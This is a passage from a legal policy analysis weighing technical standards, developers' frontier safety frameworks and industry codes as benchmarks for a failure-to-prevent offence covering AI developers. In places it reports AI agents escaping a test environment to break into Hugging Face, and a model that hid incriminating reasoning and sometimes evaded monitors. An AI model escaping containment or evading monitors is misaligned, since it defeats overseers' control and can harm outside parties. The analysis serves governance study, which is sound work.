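Under the draft, for example, senior managers at a company that sells software for ranking job applicants must adopt a quality policy, provide enough money and staff, and make a specific role responsible for approving risk controls. The company must turn the law's general requirements into features its engineers can build and check. It must write a test plan with numerical limits or other verifiable pass criteria, and finish validating the software before selling it. If it buys training data or a model, it must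 set criteria for choosing the supplier and keep checking the supplier's performance.

After the sale, the company must monitor the software for as long as anyone uses it, review both planned and unintended changes, and investigate serious incidents. It must report an incident involving critical infrastructure within 2 days, a death within 10, and any other serious incident within 15. It must also review its quality system if an investigation finds that the system was inadequate.

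The provision on consultation is weaker. The company "should consider" consulting people whose fundamental rights the software may affect, but this is only a recommendation, because standards use "shall" for requirements. A confidential channel for staff to report concerns is also optional.

### What EN 18286 covers and what is still missing

Article 17(1) of the AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to have a quality management system and lists 13 things it must include. The draft's annex matches clauses to all 13. It also covers the basic duty to prepare technical documentation (Article 11) and the monitoring of systems after release (Article 72). It leaves out Article 17(2), under which a company's effort should be proportionate to its size but must still give the protection the Act requires.

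Under the annex, EN 18286 covers risk management, the item that matters most for preventing harm, only if the company also has a risk management system that complies with Article 9. CEN and CENELEC are writing a separate standard for such systems but had not finished it by October 2026. A company can therefore follow EN 18286 in full and still have no presumption that it manages its risks properly.

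In its 2025 standardisation request, the European Commission described the Article 40 presumption as covering the requirements in Articles 9 to 15. Article 17 is outside that range, yet the draft's annex states that the presumption covers most of it. A lawyer would want to resolve this discrepancy before a client relied on the standard, and certainly before Parliament copied the arrangement into criminal law.

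The other standards the Commission requested for high-risk systems are also unfinished. The postponed rules will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the Act, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into products that other EU laws regulate.

No harmonised standard exists for general-purpose models, which include the large language models behind most AI agents. Article 40 allows for one, but European Parliament Research reports that the Commission had not requested it as of October 2026. The Commission points developers to its code of practice instead, but following the code does not give them a presumption of conformity. The companies most likely to face a charge like the one imagined over the Hugging Face break-in therefore have no harmonised standard to follow.

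### ISO/IEC 42001

Companies that want an AI standard now often turn to ISO/IEC 42001, which two international standards bodies published in 2023. It describes a management system for organisations that develop or use AI, and an outside auditor can certify that a company follows it. The standard has no special status under the AI Act. European bodies can adopt international standards as their own, but the Commission decided that the goals and definitions in ISO/IEC 42001 did not match Article 17 of the Act and asked for a new standard.

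The two texts are still closely related. The draft of EN 18286 has a table matching its chapters to those of ISO/IEC 42001, adapts several of that standard's provisions, and repeats one on recording faults unchanged. They differ mainly in purpose. Under ISO/IEC 42001, an organisation manages AI in line with objectives that it largely chooses, whereas EN 18286 requires it to identify its legal obligations and organise its work around meeting them.

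An English court could consider a certificate under ISO/IEC 42001 as one factor among several. The certificate would be good evidence that somebody had looked at how the company was run, but much weaker evidence that a particular test environment could contain a particular agent.

### What companies and courts would gain

The strongest argument for a standard is that a company can check whether its procedures are adequate before anything goes wrong, which is difficult under guidance as general as the ministers' guidance on bribery. The draft of EN 18286 requires a company to keep documents written for auditors, so the company can hire an auditor, find gaps in its procedures and fix them. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* promotes the standard on this basis, promising legal certainty and help in turning regulation into "usable engineering practice".

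A standard also works across borders. An English jury's verdict gives a developer no protection in France, but the same harmonised standard supports the presumption of conformity in all 27 EU countries. Britain could adopt the same standards fairly easily, because the British Standards Institution is still a member of CEN and CENELEC, and British product law already lets ministers "designate" standards that carry a similar presumption. Developers could then keep one set of records for several countries, though British courts would still apply British law.

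Technical standards can also provide engineering detail, which is their third advantage. EN 18286 contains little of it, but the companion standards on accuracy, robustness, logging and cybersecurity should contain more. A committee could in principle write another standard on containing experimental agents. It might require a test environment to block all outgoing connections by default, and a separate team to try to break out of it before each new model goes in. A jury could follow evidence about whether a company had done these things much more easily than a dispute between experts about whether its isolation was "strong enough".

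None of the ten areas in the Commission's request deals with that problem directly. The cybersecurity requirement comes closest, but Article 15 is mainly about stopping outsiders from manipulating an AI system, while in July 2026 outsiders needed protection from the system.

Consumers have had some say in drafting the standards. CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026) reports that the European consumer body ANEC contributed to EN 18286 from the beginning and expects the standard to strengthen safeguards. But the process is less open than Parliament's, and in November 2026 the European Ombudsman called for more openness about how the AI standards are made (*Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

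### Whether a good process shows that a system is safe

The main objection is that a management-system standard checks how a company makes decisions but does little to test whether those decisions are good. EN 18286 has to cover both hiring software and systems that help run a power grid, so it could hardly set one acceptable error rate, and it leaves that choice to the company. Under the draft, a company that changes a system must confirm that the risks remain "acceptable as determined by the provider's AI risk management system".

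Suppose a developer of hacking agents adopted a quality system of this kind for its tests. It decides in advance to accept a test environment only if no more than 1 in 1,000 simulated escape attempts succeeds. The result is 1 in 50, and the developer goes ahead anyway. It has broken its own test plan, and a prosecutor could prove that from two documents. But if the developer had set the limit at 1 in 20, the same environment would have passed without any breach of the plan.

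The prosecutor's one reply would be that the draft also requires test plans to be "aligned with best practices". This would count against the company if no other developer accepted a limit as loose as 1 in 20. But if they all did, the standard would offer no protection against a careless industry, the problem Learned Hand addressed in *The T.J. Hooper*.

Airbus's anti-corruption certificate is a warning about process standards, but they are still useful. A company that has to write down its limits, name the person who approved them and keep the results will find it harder to claim ignorance later. Such records would help the prosecution about as often as the defence. They show whether a company was organised and honest with itself, but a jury also needs to know whether the company's limits were sensible.

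EU law does not treat compliance as proof of safety either. Under Article 82 of the AI Act, if a high-risk system complies with the Act but still presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, the authorities must require the company to deal with it. The presumption therefore covers only whether the system meets the listed requirements.

### Moving the presumption into a criminal trial

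Parliament would have to adapt Article 40 for failure-to-prevent trials. The article concerns whether a product or model meets requirements listed in the AI Act, whereas the jury would have to decide whether a company took reasonable precautions against the harm that occurred. Copying the presumption word for word would establish only that the defendant had a compliant quality system or adequate logging, and the jury would still have to decide whether the defendant should have run the test.

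To make a real difference, Parliament would have to create a broader rebuttable presumption that a company had reasonable precautions if it complied with a recognised standard when the harm occurred. It would also have to specify how strong the prosecution's proof must be to rebut that presumption. In an English criminal trial, the prosecution normally has to make the jury sure, but Parliament could choose the lower civil test of more likely than not.

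The table shows how much depends on that choice. The figures are for a case in which the company has proved that it complied with the standard and the prosecution has proved everything else. They are only an illustration, because English judges do not give juries percentages.

| How likely the jury thinks it is that the precautions were inadequate | British rule now: the company must prove they were adequate | Presumption: the prosecution must make the jury sure | Presumption: the prosecution must show it is more likely than not |
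|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | Acquit | Acquit | Acquit |
| 50% | Convict | Acquit | Acquit |
| 70% | Convict | Acquit | Convict |
| Sure | Convict | Convict | Convict |

Under the civil standard of proof, the presumption changes the result only when the evidence is evenly balanced, but under the criminal standard it also protects a company whose precautions the jury thinks were probably inadequate. There is a great deal of uncertainty about what counts as good practice in AI, and under the criminal standard that uncertainty would favour the developer.

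At trial, the company would first have to prove that it had followed the standard. A certificate would help but should not be enough, because the auditor may have checked a sample of records months before the harm. The company would need its test plans, approvals and logs from the time. Small firms might find this expensive. They could still make the ordinary defence without the standard, though jurors might wonder why they had not followed it.

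The prosecution could dispute compliance, for example by showing that engineers had reduced the safeguards without the review that the standard required. If that succeeded, the presumption would no longer apply and the company would have to prove its defence in the usual way. Alternatively, the prosecution could accept that the company complied but argue that the precautions were still inadequate, perhaps because staff had warned of a danger that the standard did not address. Parliament would need to make clear that the harm alone does not rebut the presumption.

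The second route could be hard for a prosecutor, because the company knows its own precautions best. In the EU, the authorities that have to disprove conformity can demand documents and logs from a provider while its system is still in use. An English prosecutor would usually start investigating after the damage had happened and, without a specialist regulator, might have no existing records on the company.

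Parliament could reduce the problem by limiting the presumption to dangers that a standard specifically addresses. A developer that followed a detailed standard on isolating test environments would then benefit from the presumption in a dispute about isolation, but not if it had ignored warnings about something else. Under that rule, EN 18286 would have done little for OpenAI in July 2026. The standard does not specify how to contain an agent, and the monitoring duties in its draft begin only when a company puts a system on the market or into service, which probably excludes a model still under evaluation.

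## The case for developers' own safety frameworks

The companies that test experimental agents have set their own rules for this testing in their frontier safety frameworks. Parts of these frameworks apply before release, a stage that the European standards largely do not cover. A court could treat a framework as ordinary evidence, hold the company to it as a promise, or clear any company that followed its own framework.

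### What the frameworks contain

A template from METR (2025) runs from identifying risks and deciding which are acceptable to safeguards and accountability. The companies' texts have much the same parts:

- Capability thresholds: OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks biological and chemical, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement abilities. A "High" ability could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and a "Critical" one could open new routes, as OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) explains. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has four thresholds: help with known chemical or biological weapons, help with novel ones, the opportunity to sabotage high-stakes work, and the automation of research. It has no separate threshold for hacking.
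- Evaluations: under OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, the company runs tests that can rule out a dangerous ability, and consults experts if they do not. Anthropic publishes a report on its models' risks every three to six months.
- Safeguards: these include filters that block dangerous requests, protection against theft of the model, and monitoring of how staff and AI systems use it internally.
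- Governance: at Anthropic, the chief executive and a "Responsible Scaling Officer" decide whether a risk assessment is adequate. The board and the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust must also approve it if the case for going ahead depends heavily on the risks that rivals' models already pose.
- Amendment: Anthropic's board can change the policy after consulting the trust, and the company must publish the new text by the day it takes effect. It issued five versions between 24 February and 8 July 2026.

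Google DeepMind calls its thresholds "critical capability levels". In September 2025 it added one for harmful manipulation and extended its safety reviews to large-scale internal use of models that could greatly speed up AI research.

### How outsiders have graded them

In December 2025, researchers scored twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria taken from risk management in safety-critical industries, and the scores ranged from 8% to 35%. Any of the companies could have scored 52% by matching the best existing framework on each criterion.

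Nearly every framework shows the same gaps when scored in detail. Most developers score close to zero for committing to look for risks that nobody has yet identified. Every developer scores below 25% for defining how much risk it will tolerate, and developers often use words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without defining them in measurable terms.

The Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, had a panel of experts grade companies that same month on six areas, only one of which was their frameworks. Anthropic and OpenAI each received a C+ overall and Google DeepMind a C. Neither exercise measured how likely a company was to cause harm, since a developer may do more or less than it has written down. But an undefined tolerance for risk is a serious defect in court, because the jury would have nothing to compare the company's conduct with.

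### What developers can do that outsiders cannot

OpenAI's response to its Astra model shows the appeal of letting developers write the rules. On 6 August 2026, the company concluded from internal tests that it could not rule out a Critical hacking ability. The next day, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company was pausing any internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security controls. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the company's framework required the slowdown. Outside rule-makers could not have reacted that week without access to the test results.

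The measures that followed were also more specific than anything in the ministers' guidance or the European standard. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company stopped one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks and put its largest planned run on hold. In its new monitoring system, detectors read a model's internal activity, and suspicious cases go to automated investigators. If the system flags a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. The monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of the work it covers.

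Fairness is another argument for using developers' own frameworks, because a company convicted of ignoring its own published rule can hardly complain that it had no notice of what the law expected.

But OpenAI adopted most of these measures after its agents broke into Hugging Face. It acknowledged that its earlier monitoring had not covered every run in which models used tools, and that it needed to go beyond its existing framework. In late September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* stated that a framework to codify the new practices was still in progress. So for several weeks, the company's best account of good practice was in blog posts rather than in its existing framework, which a court would have looked at first.

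The framework also left OpenAI to decide when its safeguards were good enough. OpenAI released Astra, its first Critical model, on 3 September. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as its predecessor in a simulation of internal coding work. It also reports that Astra was less likely than its predecessor to reveal incriminating information in its written reasoning, and could sometimes evade the company's monitors when testers told it to. Releasing Astra may have been reasonable on balance, but a jury asked only whether OpenAI had followed its framework would not have to consider whether it was.

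### How the law already uses these texts

California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish a framework for catastrophic risks and comply with it. They must explain how they set thresholds, judge safeguards, use outside assessors and manage the risks of internal use, but the state does not prescribe how they do these things. A developer that materially changes its framework must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. A developer that breaks its framework, or makes a materially false statement about compliance, can face a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, and only the state's attorney general can sue.

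New York's RAISE Act takes a similar approach. It is due to take effect on 1 January 2027, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

These laws build on what companies were already doing. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, from the AI policy research organisation GovAI, describes the voluntary frameworks as a foundation for both state laws and the EU's AI Act. Checking compliance is the weak point. ARI's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) objects that California has no systematic way to do this and must depend on the press, whistleblowers and the attorney general's own suspicions.

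SB 53 also targets much larger disasters than the one in July, since it sets the same threshold for catastrophic risk as the FRONTIER Act. Slabe cites an analysis by Mackenzie Arnold and Stephan Llerena that found the new state laws arguably did not even require OpenAI to report the break-in.

### A framework as evidence of what the company knew

A prosecutor could use a company's framework to show that the company had foreseen the danger. In its Frontier Governance Framework, OpenAI's examples for the second of three loss-of-control tiers include a model that can find and exploit gaps in monitoring systems if it has an incentive to do so. OpenAI gave that example two months before the July break-in, so it would be hard for the company to tell a jury that nobody could have imagined such behaviour.

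van der Merwe and colleagues make a similar point about negligence claims: when developers publicly acknowledge that people could misuse their models, courts are more likely to find the misuse foreseeable. This use of a framework does not let the company set the standard, because the jury still decides what a developer with that knowledge should have done. The drawback is that a company may write less about dangers if prosecutors can quote it. Laws that require developers to cover particular risks reduce that temptation, but cannot make them write candidly.

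### A framework as a promise

SB 53 also lets the state hold a developer to its framework, though how useful that is depends on the framework's wording. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework lists sandboxed model execution, "with restricted egress by default", among its security measures. Egress means outgoing connections, so a prosecutor might argue that the July test broke this commitment. OpenAI could reply that "by default" allows exceptions, and that the framework's risk procedures apply to released models and only "in some cases" to internal ones.

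A dispute in February 2026 was about similar wording. Fortune (2026) reported a watchdog's allegation that OpenAI had violated SB 53 by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it rated High for cybersecurity, without safeguards its framework required. OpenAI said it was confident that it had complied. After the release, OpenAI called the wording of the framework it had written ambiguous, and said it had intended the safeguards only for models that could also work independently over long periods.

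Enforcing promises also gives companies a reason to make fewer of them. Anthropic and OpenAI now each maintain one document for legal compliance and another for voluntary commitments. In a post on its SB 53 compliance framework, Anthropic says its Responsible Scaling Policy remains voluntary and may go further than the framework. OpenAI wrote its Frontier Governance Framework to meet "baseline legal requirements" and keeps the Preparedness Framework for practices beyond them. There are innocent reasons for having two documents, since the laws use their own definitions and the companies operate in several countries. But the split keeps the more ambitious commitments out of the document that is most clearly legally enforceable.

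Vague commitments, like modest ones, bind a developer to little. AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* complained in 2025 that the sections on safeguards did not specify how much assurance was required, and that the framework therefore "isn't much of a commitment".

Legal requirements can at least keep a risk within the scope of a developer's framework. OpenAI dropped persuasion as a tracked category in April 2025, which the Brookings fellow Courtney Radsch told Fortune (2025) was an example of the industry's hubris. A year later, the company covered harmful manipulation in the text it wrote for the EU and California, although it called its approach exploratory and set no tiers.

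### A framework as the measure of adequacy

The rule most generous to developers would treat compliance with their own frameworks as proof of adequate precautions. Suppose two companies test hacking agents in identical environments, each with one necessary connection to an outside server. Both companies use automated monitoring, and nobody watches in real time. In its framework, the first company promises that a person will always watch such tests, while the second promises "appropriate monitoring". Agents escape from both environments through the same flaw and do the same damage.

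If following the framework is a complete defence, the second company would probably be acquitted. The first has lost that defence and would have to persuade the jury in some other way that its precautions were adequate. The only difference between them is that the first set itself a higher standard. Its lawyers would delete the promise before the next test, and lawyers at other companies would advise against ever making one.

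The company could also change the rule shortly before it took the risk. If OpenAI had amended its framework in June 2026 to permit tests with reduced safeguards and open connections, the July test would have complied, and under this third use of a framework the company would be acquitted. Under the first use, as evidence, the amendment would help the prosecution by showing that managers had considered the danger and chosen to accept it.

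A legal minimum would limit the problem, and the FRONTIER Act would have a public official set one. But then the official would decide what was adequate, and the company would use its framework only to explain how it complied.

### Anthropic's change of policy in February 2026

Anthropic described its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that kept the risks "below acceptable levels". According to GovAI, the original 2023 version committed the company to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level of capability. On 24 February 2026, Anthropic replaced this commitment with one list of what it plans to do regardless of what its rivals do and another of what it thinks the whole industry should do. It says it cannot commit to following the second list unilaterally.

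Anthropic's reason is a collective action problem. If one careful developer stops while others continue, the least careful developers set the pace, and the one that stopped can no longer do safety research on the most advanced models. The revised policy still includes some conditional promises. If Anthropic has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay development until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. Anthropic also says it may pause in other circumstances.

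Chris Painter of METR, who had seen a draft, worried that without clear thresholds the danger could grow gradually, with no single moment that raised the alarm. Another objection is that a promise to pause was most valuable in the situation Anthropic now cites, when competition made pausing difficult. Anthropic makes a serious argument about what is best for the world, but a criminal court would ask a different question. It would not accept the defence that competitors would have gone ahead anyway, just as it would not accept that defence from a haulage company with unsafe brakes.

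The change was at least public. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reported in 2025 that the company had dropped an earlier promise about its next safety level, and that its version history page did not explicitly highlight this, although a marked-up copy linked there did. The policy's current changelog explains the decision to drop the promise. Two months before the February rewrite, Anthropic had praised SB 53 for ensuring that companies could not quietly abandon such commitments. The law makes it harder to do so quietly, but companies can still abandon them.

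### Whether rivals and reviewers keep the texts honest

Defenders of self-written frameworks can reply that competitors and outside experts would expose a weak one. But competition can loosen safeguards as well as strengthen them. Anthropic promises to make a significant effort to match a rival's safeguard if it is clearly better and Anthropic could adopt it at similar cost, though it may not delay a model in the meantime. OpenAI may adjust its requirements if another company releases a high-risk model without comparable protection, provided that overall risk does not increase, The Decoder reported. Google DeepMind warned in the February 2025 version of its framework that its adoption of the safeguards might depend on whether others adopted similar ones.

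Each of these clauses is defensible on its own, but together they mean that one developer's decision to cut safeguards could let several others weaken their commitments, and each could then use the others' conduct as an excuse. Judges have long refused to excuse carelessness because a whole industry shares it, but they would have to accept that excuse if Parliament had made each company's framework conclusive on whether its procedures were adequate.

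Outside review is more promising. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced on 16 November 2026 that METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce would assess its models and safeguards from inside the company. The arrangements cover conflicts of interest, disputes and publication. Reviewers with that access could tell a court whether the monitoring worked as described. The programme is still a pilot, and the company being assessed set it up.

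Anthropic must obtain a full external review of a risk report only if the report covers a model that passes the company's threshold for automating research and the report omits information that outsiders would need. Its trust can also request a review at other times. Anthropic itself decides whether a model has passed the threshold. It revised the definition in April and July, noting that the threshold had "proven difficult to operationalize". A separate review, about once a year, checks whether the company followed its main procedures but does not examine the results.

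Anthropic acknowledges in its policy that one developer's idea of good risk assessment may differ greatly from another's. It concludes that the best arrangement is probably for third parties to govern all the relevant developers and determine which of their safety arguments are adequate.

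## The case for industry-drafted codes approved by a public authority

Under co-regulation, a developer could not lower the standard by editing its own policy, because a single code would cover the whole industry and a public authority would have to approve any change. Four existing or proposed arrangements divide the work differently.

| Arrangement | Who drafts | Who approves | If the draft is inadequate | What compliance earns |
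|---|---|---|---|---|
| Australia's online safety codes | Trade associations | The online safety regulator | The regulator refuses it and can write a binding standard | The codes are mandatory, so a company that complies avoids penalties |
| EU code of practice for general-purpose AI | Independent experts, with input from developers | The European Commission and member states assess it | The Commission can impose common rules | A recognised way to show compliance, but no presumption of conformity |
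| UK guidance on tax evasion | Trade bodies | The Chancellor of the Exchequer | The government's general guidance still applies | Useful evidence for the defence, but no safe harbour |
| Licensed private standard-setters (proposed in the US) | Private bodies | A public authority licenses the body | The authority can revoke the licence | Protection from some civil claims |

### Australia's online safety codes

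Australia's Online Safety Act 2021 requires the eSafety Commissioner, who regulates online safety, to ask trade associations for draft codes on illegal and age-restricted material. According to eSafety, the Commissioner may register a draft, which makes it enforceable, only if it provides "appropriate community safeguards". She may write her own standard only if the draft fails that test. Parliament can strike down her standards but not industry codes, so the codes get less parliamentary scrutiny.

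The Commissioner, Julie Inman Grant, requested eight codes in April 2022. After more than a year of drafts and feedback, she accepted five, refused two and held one back. eSafety said it refused the code for apps, websites and file storage because it did not require services such as iCloud or Google Drive to detect known child abuse material. It said the code for messaging, games and dating services did not require email services or some partially encrypted messaging services to do so. In its formal decision on the code for apps, websites and file storage, eSafety (2023) cited the lack of appropriate community safeguards and announced that it would prepare a standard.

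The third code, on search engines, had gone out of date during the review because companies had announced they were building generative AI into search. Inman Grant gave the associations four weeks to revise it and registered a new version that September. Communications Alliance (2023), one of the drafting bodies, welcomed the acceptance of the other five codes as recognition of their substantial safeguards.

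Because the regulator refused the two drafts it thought too weak, the services they covered went an extra year without binding rules. eSafety's *Register of industry codes and industry standards for online safety* shows that the five accepted codes took effect in December 2023, and the two standards that replaced the refused drafts took effect in December 2024.

A second set of codes, on material unsuitable for children, followed a similar course. According to eSafety's *Background to the Age-Restricted Codes*, Inman Grant told the associations in April 2025 that their drafts were not good enough. She registered three revised codes in June and asked for changes to the rest. One of her main concerns was that the measures on AI companion chatbots did not cover chatbot features inside messaging and social media services. The associations returned final drafts in July, and she registered six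 more codes in September.

eSafety says these codes require companion chatbots to provide crisis and mental health information, and to either use suitable age checks or not generate sexually explicit and similar material. A company that breaches a direction to comply can face a civil penalty of up to A$49.5 million.

Inman Grant called the result a success for co-regulation. But in eSafety's *New industry codes seek to take on AI chatbots that encourage suicide*, she also said that the codes formalised good practice that many major services already followed, and that the public could be confident they represented what the industry thought proportionate and feasible. That is a good reason to expect companies to comply, but a weaker reason to think the measures are sufficient.

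### Why Australia is moving away from industry drafting

The Australian Government's *Report of the Statutory Review of the Online Safety Act 2021* (2025), by the former consumer regulator Delia Rickard, recommended that the online safety regulator draft the codes instead of industry. Rickard proposed a general duty of care, with codes where companies needed more direction. She expected the regulator to draft faster than industry and to spare trade associations the work. She also opposed safe harbours, because people will find better protections between revisions of a code, and companies should still have a reason to adopt them.

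The dates only weakly support the argument about speed. Industry's first five codes took 14 months from request to registration. The regulator's two standards took nearly 13 months from when it rejected industry's drafts, and it already had those drafts to work from. The first three codes in the second set took 12 months. In every case, much of the time went on consultation and revision, which a regulator would also need.

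In April 2026, the Australian Government's *Government Response to the Independent Review of the Online Safety Act 2021* supported Rickard's recommendation in principle, but gave the power to make rules to the government, subject to scrutiny by Parliament. A month later, the government's *A Digital Duty of Care for Australia* said that the communications minister would make the rules or direct eSafety to make them, and that the existing codes would serve as a baseline. The government's draft *Online Safety Amendment (Digital Duty of Care) Bill 2026*, published in September, would repeal the code scheme a year after Royal Assent. In late November, ABC News' *Australia passes online safety law, putting Big Tech at risk* reported that Parliament had passed the new law. If the final Act kept the repeal, the codes on chatbots will have been in force for less than two years when it takes effect.

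Rickard concluded that the current rules as a whole were not sufficient, but did not isolate the effect of letting industry draft them. There is also little evidence on whether the codes reduced harm. In its *Age-Restricted Material Codes fact sheet* (2026), the regulator, eSafety, was still promising to monitor how companies implemented them. It has reported that some of the four companion chatbot companies to which it sent legal demands for information in October 2025 improved their age checks afterwards. Those demands may have mattered as much as the codes, which did not apply to chatbots until March 2026.

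### The EU code of practice

The EU drew on industry's knowledge but assigned the drafting to independent experts. In 2024 the AI Office appointed 13 of them, including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, to lead working groups on a code for general-purpose models. Nearly a thousand participants from companies, universities and civil society could comment on successive drafts, and model developers also had their own workshops with the experts. The final text came out on 10 July 2025, after heavy lobbying.

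Its chapters on transparency and copyright are for general-purpose models at large. The chapter on safety and security is only for the most advanced ones, which the AI Act describes as posing "systemic risk". A developer that signs it agrees to:

- write a safety and security framework and keep it up to date
- assess at least four risks: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, loss of control, cyber-attacks, and harmful manipulation
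- decide in advance what level of risk it will accept, and explain why
- test the model, in most cases with independent outside evaluators as well
- protect the model from theft, including by insiders
- send the AI Office a report on the model's risks and safeguards when it puts the model on the European market
- report serious incidents, within deadlines that depend on the harm.

The third item limits what the public veto achieves, because the Commission approved a procedure for setting a risk tolerance, but each developer still proposes the tolerance itself. This is a clear improvement on the voluntary frameworks, since the developer has to justify its choice to an authority that can demand evidence. But the code contains no figure that would tell a court how strongly to isolate a hacking agent.

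OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral were among the companies that signed the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice in 2025. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta refused to sign, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the AI Act. The Act still binds developers that don't sign the code, including Meta.

Signing the code makes a company's dealings with the regulator easier. Until a harmonised standard exists, a signatory can rely on the code to show that it meets its obligations, and the Commission has said it will focus on whether signatories follow the code. Other companies must show compliance in their own way, for example by comparing their measures with the code's, and can expect more requests for information. These advantages have mattered more since August 2026, when the Commission gained the power to fine developers. The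 Act also requires the Commission to take commitments under a code into account when it sets a fine, but it can still find that a signatory broke the law. Four months of enforcement is too short to show whether signatories are safer than other companies.

### Approved guidance in British tax law

Parliament already allows a mild form of co-regulation for one failure-to-prevent offence. Section 47 of the Criminal Finances Act 2017 lets the Chancellor approve guidance written by others, and UK Finance, the banks' trade body, used this route to produce detailed guidance for financial firms. The later offence of failing to prevent fraud has no equivalent provision.

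The 2017 Act does not specify how much weight approval carries at trial. A bank could show the jury that it had followed a text the government had approved, which ought to be persuasive, but the jury could still find its procedures unreasonable. The tax authority brought its first charge under the Act only in 2025, against an accountancy firm, so courts have had almost no opportunity to settle the question.

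Money-laundering law is clearer. Section 330 of the Proceeds of Crime Act 2002 makes it a crime for people in regulated businesses not to report suspicions of money laundering. When deciding whether a defendant committed this offence, a court must consider whether they followed relevant guidance that the Treasury had approved. A group of financial trade associations writes the best-known guidance of this kind. Parliament could copy this rule almost word for word for an AI offence, with developers drafting guidance on isolating test environments and a minister approving it.

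### Licensed private standard-setters

In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Dean Ball, an American policy writer who also worked on AI at the White House that year, proposes that a public body license private organisations to write safety standards and certify developers against them. The government would approve the organisations but leave the content of the standards to them. Developers that chose to take part would be protected from civil claims over harm caused by customers who misused their models, unless the developer had been reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent.

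Ball argues, in part, that a private body could attract talented engineers by paying more than a government agency, and could revise its standards faster without public rule-making. If several bodies held licences, they could try different methods, and the government could compare the results.

California's SB 813, which Senator Jerry McNerney introduced in 2025, took up a similar idea. The state's attorney general would have designated "multistakeholder regulatory organizations" to certify models, and one version would have had courts presume that a certified developer had taken reasonable care in lawsuits over injury or property damage. The bill stalled in the state Senate that year. The federal FRONTIER Act would instead protect the licensed verifiers.

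Ball's shield would not have protected OpenAI over the break-in at Hugging Face, because no customer had misused anything. It also covers only civil claims. Extending it to a failure-to-prevent offence would make a private certificate nearly a safe harbour against a criminal charge.

### How far a public veto can correct a weak draft

The case for all these designs is that judging a draft is easier than writing one. Engineers at several developers could explain how agents have escaped test environments and which barriers have held. A regulator with a much smaller staff could then ask outside experts what the draft had missed. Companies would also struggle to convince a court that a precaution was impractical if their own association had recommended it.

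The danger is that an industry association will write down what its members already do. Something like this happened in Australia, where the refused drafts left out a measure that would have obliged large storage services to do more. Inman Grant's power to write the rules herself was a safeguard, and she used it. But she had to judge whether each draft was acceptable, a lower test than whether it was the best available. Codifying existing practice can still help in an industry with many small or careless firms, because it brings them up to the leaders' level. But only a few companies develop the most advanced AI, and they would probably draft the code, so there would be fewer weak firms to bring up to standard. Europe's use of independent drafters addresses the danger of codifying existing practice more directly than a veto does.

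A veto is also hard to use when a deadline is close. The EU code was due by 2 May 2025 but came out ten weeks late. On 1 August, the Commission and the member states' AI Board confirmed that it was adequate, and developers' legal obligations began the next day. The text may well have deserved approval, but a refusal would have left companies without detailed guidance when they needed it. In Australia, refusal meant a year's delay for the services concerned.

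Parliament could reduce that pressure by having the regulator prepare a fallback text while industry is still drafting. A failure-to-prevent offence would also help, because it can operate without a code. If the regulator refused a weak draft, developers would still have to prove to a jury that their precautions were reasonable, which would give them a reason to submit a better draft.

Licensed private bodies raise a different problem. Developers choose and presumably pay them, so a body known for strictness may lose clients to a more lenient one. Both proposals try to prevent this. Ball would have the government review each licence periodically and revoke it if the body ignored violations. Under SB 813, the attorney general could have revoked a designation if the body lost its independence from the industry, if its methods became obsolete or if a model it had certified caused significant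 harm. These powers work mainly after something has gone wrong, and a government might hesitate to revoke a licence that several large companies relied on.

Evidence from another industry suggests that inspectors report more truthfully when the companies they inspect don't choose or pay them. In Gujarat, India, factories used to choose and pay the auditors who measured their pollution. These auditors often reported pollution just below the legal limit when it was above it. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year experiment in which some factories were instead assigned auditors at random. A central fund paid these auditors, and other inspectors rechecked some of their readings. The assigned auditors reported more truthfully, and the factories they audited cut pollution.

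Pollution is much easier to measure than the strength of a test environment, so the effect might be smaller in AI. But a legislature that adopted Ball's scheme could assign developers to licensed bodies and pay those bodies from a common levy. This would make the scheme less attractive to developers, who could no longer choose their certifier.

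## Who has the technical knowledge to judge AI safety practice

Judges and jurors would start a trial of an AI developer knowing less about AI than regulators, standards bodies or developers do. They would learn what they needed from expert witnesses, most of them chosen and paid by the two sides. Courts already try cases about surgery and aircraft this way, but AI cases are harder because specialists still disagree about how to test AI.

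### How courts decide which experts to hear

Under the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Criminal Practice Directions 2023* (2023), an English criminal court admits an expert's opinion if it is relevant, covers something the court is unlikely to know, comes from a competent witness and is reliable enough. To assess reliability, the judge may consider the quality of the data, the validity of the method, the margin of uncertainty, and whether other specialists have reviewed the material. The judge may also consider whether the expert followed established practice and, if experts disagree, where the opinion falls within the range of views.

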